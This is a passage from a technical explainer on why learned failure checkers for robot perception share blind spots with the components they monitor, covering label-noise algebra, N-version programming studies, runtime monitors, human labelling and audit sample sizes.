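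They then tested whether the cause was too little training. They froze DUSt3R, one of the seven networks, and trained a new confidence layer on top of it. This layer is similar to a checker but uses DUSt3R's internal features. Its confidence was accurate on the frames used in training but too high on other frames. Two other networks, MonST3R and St4RTrack, showed the same pattern. MonST3R's errors were 1.38 times the predicted size on its training scenes and 2.34 times on unseen scenes from the same datasets. For St4RTrack, the ratio rose from 0.98 to 6.05.

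The networks did no worse on datasets that none of them had trained on, so unfamiliar data cannot be the whole explanation. Changing how the software scales the reconstructed scene before measuring errors had a larger effect. Deng and colleagues also found a simple correction that uses two constants per network. With constants fitted on other datasets, it reduced the median error ratio on a new dataset from 2.4 to 1.35. But even with constants fitted on the same dataset, about two thirds of the scenes had clearly wrong error ranges, and the researchers found no way to predict which ones without labels from those scenes.

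Further training helped more. On a dataset that DUSt3R had already trained on, about 300 additional training steps reduced the ratio from 2.79 to 1.10. Deng and colleagues expect a few hundred steps on labelled scenes from a new setting to have the same effect, but did not test this.

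## Whether a checker shares the blind spots of its component

The checker for GA-Net learned from true depths, and it still missed about a quarter of the failures in the unfamiliar neighbourhood. On a real robot the labels can be wrong as well. A checker can stay silent about its component's errors for three separate reasons:

- Labels: the supervisor makes the same error as the component, so the software labels the output as correct.
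- Input: the image that the checker receives does not show what went wrong.
- Training data: neither model has trained on the situation, or the component has trained on the same images as the checker and makes few errors on them.

These need different remedies. A better supervisor, for example, does nothing for a checker whose image lacks the evidence.

### What a checker learns from wrong labels

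For an input x, such as an image patch, let P(fail | x) be the probability that the component is wrong on inputs like x. Let m(x) be the shared-miss rate, the probability that the supervisor makes the same error when the component is wrong. Let a(x) be the probability that the software records a failure when the component is right, for example because the supervisor is wrong.

A failure label can arise in two ways. The component may fail and the supervisor contradict it, which has a probability of P(fail | x)(1 − m(x)). Or the component may be right and the software record a failure anyway, which has a probability of (1 − P(fail | x))a(x). Both cannot happen at once, so the probabilities add up:

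P(label | x) = P(fail | x)(1 − m(x)) + (1 − P(fail | x))a(x)

With enough data, an ordinary classifier learns the left-hand side, the probability of a failure label. The difference can be large, as in this invented example:

| Patch | Component fails | m | a | Probability of a failure label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blank wall | 30% | 0.10 | 0.01 | 27.7% |
| Glass door | 80% | 0.95 | 0.01 | 4.2% |

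If the robot slows down whenever the predicted probability of failure exceeds 10%, it will slow down at the wall but not at the door, where the component fails far more often. Recording more doors would only make the 4.2% estimate more precise.

Shared misses do much more damage when they are concentrated on certain kinds of input than when they are spread evenly. If m were 0.3 for every input and a were 0, all the probabilities would shrink to 70% of their true values. Their order would stay the same, and a developer could compensate by lowering the threshold from 10% to 7%. If m + a is greater than 1, the probability of a failure label falls as the true failure probability rises, as happened in the label inversion with the robot's shadow.

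In principle, a developer who has estimated m and a can solve the equation for the true probability:

P(fail | x) = (P(label | x) − a(x)) / (1 − m(x) − a(x))

For the door, this gives 0.032 / 0.04, or 80%. But if the developer estimates m at 0.90 instead of 0.95, the result is 36%, and an estimate of 0.97 gives an impossible 160%. The correction is reliable when m is small, but it is hardly needed then.

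### Scores that favour the worse checker

Suppose a component fails on 300 patches because of missing texture and on 100 because of glass. The supervisor exposes 90% of the texture failures and 10% of the glass failures, which gives 270 + 10 = 280 failure labels. One checker flags 90% of the texture failures and none of the glass failures, while another flags 90% of both. For simplicity, neither checker raises false alarms.

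| | Flags texture only | Flags texture and glass |
|---|---|---|
| Recall against the labels | 243 of 280 (87%) | 252 of 280 (90%) |
| Precision against the labels | 243 of 270 (90%) | 252 of 360 (70%) |
| True recall | 270 of 400 (67.5%) | 360 of 400 (90%) |
| True precision | 100% | 100% |

The texture-only checker has 87% recall against the labels but catches only 67.5% of the actual failures. Most of the second checker's correct warnings about glass count as false alarms, because the labels mark the component as correct there. Its F1 score against the labels is 0.79, compared with 0.88 for the texture-only checker, so a developer who chose by F1 would pick the checker that misses every glass door.

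This is why a larger test set would not have revealed the shared misses in IVOA, whose test labels also came from the Kinect.

### When the image does not show the cause

Perfect labels would still leave some failures out of reach. Mud on the right lens, for example, does not show in the left image that IVOA's checker receives. Suppose the right lens is muddy in 2% of frames and the component always fails then, while it fails in 1% of the other frames. The left image is the same in both cases, so the best possible prediction is the average:

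0.02 × 1 + 0.98 × 0.01 = 0.0298

The checker would predict about 3% every time. That is correct on average, so it would pass a test of its probabilities. But it would never give a warning, and it would miss all the failures caused by mud, which are two thirds of the total.

A monitor that reads only a detector's boxes and confidence scores has a similar blind spot when the detector misses an object. *TRIM* (2026), a monitor for lidar object detectors, therefore uses statistics of the detector's internal activity.

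The right kind of extra information can fill such gaps. Rabiee and Biswas suggest giving the checker the robot's control commands along with the sensor data. For IV-SLAM, a command to turn sharply would be evidence of trouble that a single image does not contain. To catch missed objects, the monitor in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (2026) uses features from a general-purpose vision model, while earlier monitors mostly relied on signals from inside the detector. This could help when the detector has never learned to respond to some object, because the general-purpose model was trained on far more varied images. It would not help when the object is invisible in the image, since both models use the same pixels.

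### When the training data contain too few errors

The GA-Net experiment already showed one problem with training data, which is that neither model may have trained on some kinds of object. A second problem arises when the checker learns from the images its component trained on, because the component can fail much less often on those than on new ones. If a depth network fails on 6% of the pixels in new images but on only 1% in its training images, a checker that learns from the training images will underestimate the failure rate on new images by a factor of six. It may also learn the wrong causes of failure. If the network has memorised the few wire fences in its training images, its depths there are correct and labelled as such, so the checker learns that fences are safe. When the network fails on a new fence, the checker misses it, even though every training label was right. Something similar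 happened with DUSt3R's new confidence layer, which was accurate on its training frames and overconfident on others.

To give the checker realistic errors from all the recordings, a developer can split them into five parts and train five copies of the component, each without one of the parts. Each copy then labels the part it was not trained on. This takes five training runs, and the labels probably overstate the final component's errors a little because each copy was trained on a fifth less data.

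A robot that collects labels after training gets realistic errors without any copies, but it may take months to drive past its first wire fence. Rabiee and Biswas suggest letting the checker guide the route planner towards places that would supply more informative data, though they have not built this.

### Programs that fail on the same inputs

Automatic labelling depends most on the route through the labels, so the likely size of m matters. Software engineers studied a version of this question in the 1980s. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and a computer runs all the versions and takes the majority answer. Some advocates also proposed a way to test software with little effort: run two versions on a great many inputs and treat the output as correct wherever they agree, which is the same rule that consistency labels use.

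Both ideas rest on the assumption that separately written programs seldom fail on the same input. Knight and Leveson (1986) tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California at Irvine wrote 27 programs from the same specification, without discussing the work with each other. Each program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Knight and Leveson then ran one million random tests and compared every output with that of a heavily tested 28th program.

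Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right in 99% of the tests. Given their individual failure rates, two or more would have failed together in about 127 tests if their failures had been independent. Two or more actually failed together in 1,255 tests, about ten times as many, and eight failed at once in two tests.

The failures of some pairs of programs overlapped almost completely. One program from Virginia failed 323 times, and one program from Irvine failed in every one of those tests, although the Irvine program failed in fewer than one test in 1,000 overall. One shared fault was a mistake in geometry. Three points lie on a straight line if the angle at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case. This mistake made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed every time the second did.

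The 28th program acted as the supervisor in this experiment. Knight and Leveson acknowledge that they would have missed a fault common to all 28 programs, but such a fault would only add to the overlap they measured.

The programs were short, at 327 to 1,004 lines, and most of the programmers had little professional experience. Knight and Leveson limit their conclusion to this one application. Supporters of N-version programming attacked the result, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson stress that they had examined only one hypothesis, that failures are statistically independent. Their data show that nobody should calculate the value of a second version by multiplying failure rates, but they do not show that a second version is useless.

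### Why hard inputs make failures coincide

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, explain why separate work does not produce independent failures. Let θ(x) be the share of all programmers who would get input x wrong. If two programs come from this population at random, the probability that both fail on x is θ(x)². Averaged over all inputs, this gives:

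P(both fail) = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

The first term is what independence would predict. The variance is never negative, and it is zero only if all inputs are equally hard.

Suppose half of all programs fail on each input in a hard 1%, and one in 1,000 fails on each of the rest. The average failure rate is then 0.6%. If two programs failed independently, they would both fail on 36 inputs in a million, but here they both fail on about 2,500. If one program supervised the other, it would also fail in 42% of the other's failures on average. This shared-miss rate would hold even if separate teams wrote the two programs without communicating.

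Adding more supervisors of the same kind can increase the chance of a miss. If three supervisors each independently miss a glass door 60% of the time, their majority vote misses it about 65% of the time.

Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to programs developed by different methods and showed that using different methods makes simultaneous failures less likely. Each method has its own difficulty function, and the variance in the formula becomes a covariance, which can be negative. In the example, suppose a different 1% of inputs are hard for the supervisor. The component and supervisor then fail together on about 11 inputs in a million, fewer than if their failures were independent, and the shared-miss rate drops from 42% to 0.2%.

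If only a tenth of the component's hard inputs are also hard for the supervisor, the average shared-miss rate is about 4%. A developer might accept that figure, but the rate is still 50% on inputs that are hard for both. The average is a poor guide to whether a checker has a blind spot, because a blind spot is a set of inputs where the rate is far above average.

A slightly different input is sometimes enough to expose an error. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) cites an experiment in which Ammann and Knight took the programs from the 1986 study and, after a failure, ran the same program again on slightly changed data. The probability that it failed again ranged from 0 to 99%, depending on the fault. Tracking breaks can expose errors near the lower end of that range, while an object that the detector misses in every frame is at the upper end.

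### Overlap between neural networks

The evidence for separately trained perception networks is less direct. The untuned GA-Net ensemble caught almost none of the failures in the unfamiliar neighbourhood. Its three networks may have made the same errors, but the formula for the failure probability could also explain the result. It rates a failure as more likely than not only when the standard deviation of the three depths reaches about 1.5 metres. If the depths are wrong by 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5 metres, the networks clearly disagree, but the standard deviation is only 0.8 metres. The result is therefore consistent with a high overlap in the networks' errors, but it doesn't measure that overlap.

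Networks of different design may overlap too, since the same pictures tended to fool the twelve that Karim and colleagues tested.

The closest recent measurement for monitors comes from aircraft landing. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) tested a camera-based target detector with monitors that check whether the system was designed for the current conditions, monitors that look for unfamiliar data, and monitors that use signals from the detector itself. Their combined gain in safety almost equalled the sum of their separate gains, so they caught mostly different errors. But together they rejected only about half of the sources of error and reduced the system's availability by about 0.3 on the paper's scale.

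The monitors that depend on the detector's own signals were also more sensitive to disturbances that affect the detector. Monitors for unfamiliar data do not depend on how well the detector performs, so they can reject images on which it works well. The paper therefore recommends filtering out clearly unfamiliar images first and applying the detector-based monitors to the rest. Any of the three routes could explain the half of the errors that got through, and the experiment does not distinguish between them.

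### Choosing a supervisor that fails elsewhere

Littlewood and colleagues note that aircraft designers have long dealt with shared failures by using instruments that work on different physical principles to estimate quantities such as speed or altitude. A robot can do the same, as the IV-SLAM robot did with its lidar. For glass doors, the supervisor would have to use sound or touch instead of light.

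A checker with a different sensor can still share its component's blind spots if the software applies the same rule to both sensors' data. IVOA's labelling software applied its 10-centimetre rule to both sensors. A table top 70 centimetres above the floor lies outside both checks, so even with a perfect depth camera the software would count the patch below it as correctly clear, and m is 1 for obstacles of that kind.

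*Independent Verification Paths Are Not Independent* (2026) describes a shared blind spot in software that processes a satellite catalogue. Two checks that were meant to be independent imported the same constants for interpreting status codes. Because they shared these constants, the checks could not disagree about a code on any record, even though some of the interpretations were wrong. The author found the errors only by going back to the catalogue's own definitions. The equivalent for a robot would be to work out what counts as an obstacle for that vehicle and measure a few real ones, rather than add another sensor.

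A supervisor can also become less useful over time. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines a trade-off in N-version programming: debugging makes each version more reliable but may make the versions less diverse. Something similar would happen if developers retrained a component on consistency labels. The component with 400 failures, 280 of them labelled, has an average shared-miss rate of 30%. If retraining removes four fifths of the labelled failures and none of the others, 176 failures remain, and the supervisor exposes only 56 of them. The component fails much less often, but the shared-miss rate rises to 68%. A checker trained on the new labels would cover less than a third of the remaining failures.

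A falling number of disagreements is therefore poor evidence that few errors remain. Retraining still helps, since 176 failures are better than 400.

### What a few human labels added

People can supply labels where the automatic ones fail, but human labels are expensive. In *FailureSpot*, Ma, Liu and Zhu (2026) measured how much a small number of them adds. They worked with vision-language-action models, neural networks that control a robot arm from camera images and a written instruction. A small extra network predicts at each step whether the arm is failing at its task. Its input is the model's internal activity instead of the raw image, so it is not strictly a checker, but its labels raise the same problem.

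The automatic labels come from the planned movements. Two of the models, π0 and π0-FAST, plan a short series of movements, carry out the first few and then plan again. Consecutive plans overlap, so the software can measure how much they differ. The third model, OpenVLA, plans one movement at a time, and the software compares each movement with the one before. The software adds two measures of movement size to this inconsistency, smooths the values over time and scales the total to between 0 and 1. A higher value means stronger evidence of failure.

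Ma and colleagues first trained the extra network on these values alone. They then watched recordings frame by frame, marked where each failure began, and trained the network further on a few of these recordings, choosing the ones on which it was most uncertain. They give the share used as 15% of the training recordings in one place and 15% of all recordings from the training tasks in another, which would be about 14 or about 23 recordings per model.

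The table gives the AUROC for single steps, as a percentage. Guessing would score 50. Each figure is the average of the scores on training tasks and on new tasks.

| Training | π0 | π0-FAST | OpenVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic labels only | 33.7 | 71.1 | 57.1 |
| Human labels only | 70.9 | 78.3 | 40.3 |
| Both, recordings chosen at random | 79.5 | 72.3 | 60.5 |
| Both, most uncertain recordings | 92.9 | 83.5 | 68.8 |

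Trained only on automatic labels, the network did worse than guessing on π0, usually giving a failing step a lower score than a normal one. Ma and colleagues observed that π0 commonly fails by repeating the same unsuccessful grasp. Repeated grasps are consistent with each other, so the labels probably marked this failure as normal behaviour and the network learned to do the same, although Ma and colleagues did not test this explanation.

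The other two models fit this explanation. π0-FAST tends to swing the arm about, which makes its movements both large and inconsistent, and the automatic labels worked best on this model. OpenVLA often freezes, so its movements are tiny, and a simple sum cannot flag both unusually small and unusually large movements as signs of failure.

The human labels corrected much of this. Adding a human-labelled recording also improved the scores much more than adding an automatically labelled one. When people labelled recordings chosen at random, starting with automatic labels gave better results than human labels alone on π0 and OpenVLA, but worse results on π0-FAST. Choosing the most uncertain recordings for people to label added between 8 and 13 points.

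All of this took place in simulation on ten tasks, and the network trained on three of them. For OpenVLA, the final network was no better than guessing at telling failed runs from successful ones (50.5), though it ranked single steps fairly well.

The survey *Physical AI* (2026) makes a similar distinction between monitors. Consistency checks detect erratic behaviour, but a robot that acts consistently and still fails needs a monitor that assesses task progress. According to the survey, no single method detects every failure.

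Choosing cases by uncertainty has a weakness that did not show up with π0. A prediction is most uncertain near 50%. In the earlier example, the checker predicts 27.7% for the blank wall and 4.2% for the glass door, so this method would send people pictures of the wall rather than the door. It finds cases where the labels conflict, but in a blind spot the labels agree and are wrong.

### Auditing the frames without an alarm

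To audit a checker, people inspect a random sample of the frames on which it gave no warning and count how often the component was wrong. Because the sample is random, the checker's output does not affect which of these frames they inspect.

Suppose the checker that ignores glass ran on 100,000 patches and gave its 270 correct warnings. The other 99,730 patches contain 130 failures, 100 of them on glass. A random sample of 3,000 of these would contain about three glass failures on average, with a 5% chance of containing none. At ten seconds per patch, one person could inspect the sample in a little over eight hours. The inspection would very probably uncover a fault that no amount of testing against the automatic labels could reveal.

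An audit that finds no failures still gives an upper limit on the failure rate. If the true rate is r, the probability of finding no failures in n independent frames is (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives a limit of roughly 3/n, so 3,000 clean frames give 95% confidence that the rate is below about 0.1%. For 99% confidence in the same limit, Littlewood and colleagues give about 4,600 frames.

This holds only if the frames are independent. At 30 images per second, 3,000 consecutive images cover 100 seconds of driving and perhaps two rooms. The sample should come from many drives, in the places and at the times of day the robot will work.

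An audit can also overlook a rare cause. A kind of failure that occurs in one silent frame in 10,000 has only a 26% chance of appearing in a sample of 3,000. Developers who suspect glass doors can draw extra frames from buildings that have them and calculate m separately for those frames, but they can't do this for causes nobody has thought of.

The auditors need better evidence than the checker's image. A person can recognise a glass door by its handle, but cannot tell from a photograph whether a striped wall is 10 metres away or 12.5. To find distance errors, someone has to measure the scene in person with a tape measure or a laser, which makes each frame far more work to audit.

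Auditing a checker's alarms is harder than auditing the cases where it raised none, because the robot reacts to alarms. If the robot slows down after a warning and nothing happens, the warning may have been needless, or it may have prevented a collision. *Physical AI* makes the general point that an alarm is not false just because an intervention prevented the failure. To count false alarms, auditors therefore have to check whether the component was wrong, not whether the robot crashed.

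Audits cannot confirm very low failure rates. To show with 95% confidence that unnoticed failures occur in fewer than one frame in a million, an audit would need about three million independent frames without a failure. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli argue that at the reliability levels required of life-critical software, no experiment can justify the assumption that separate versions of a program fail independently, and that the subjective arguments for independence are too weak to replace an experiment. The same limit applies to a developer's claim that a component and its supervisor almost never fail together.
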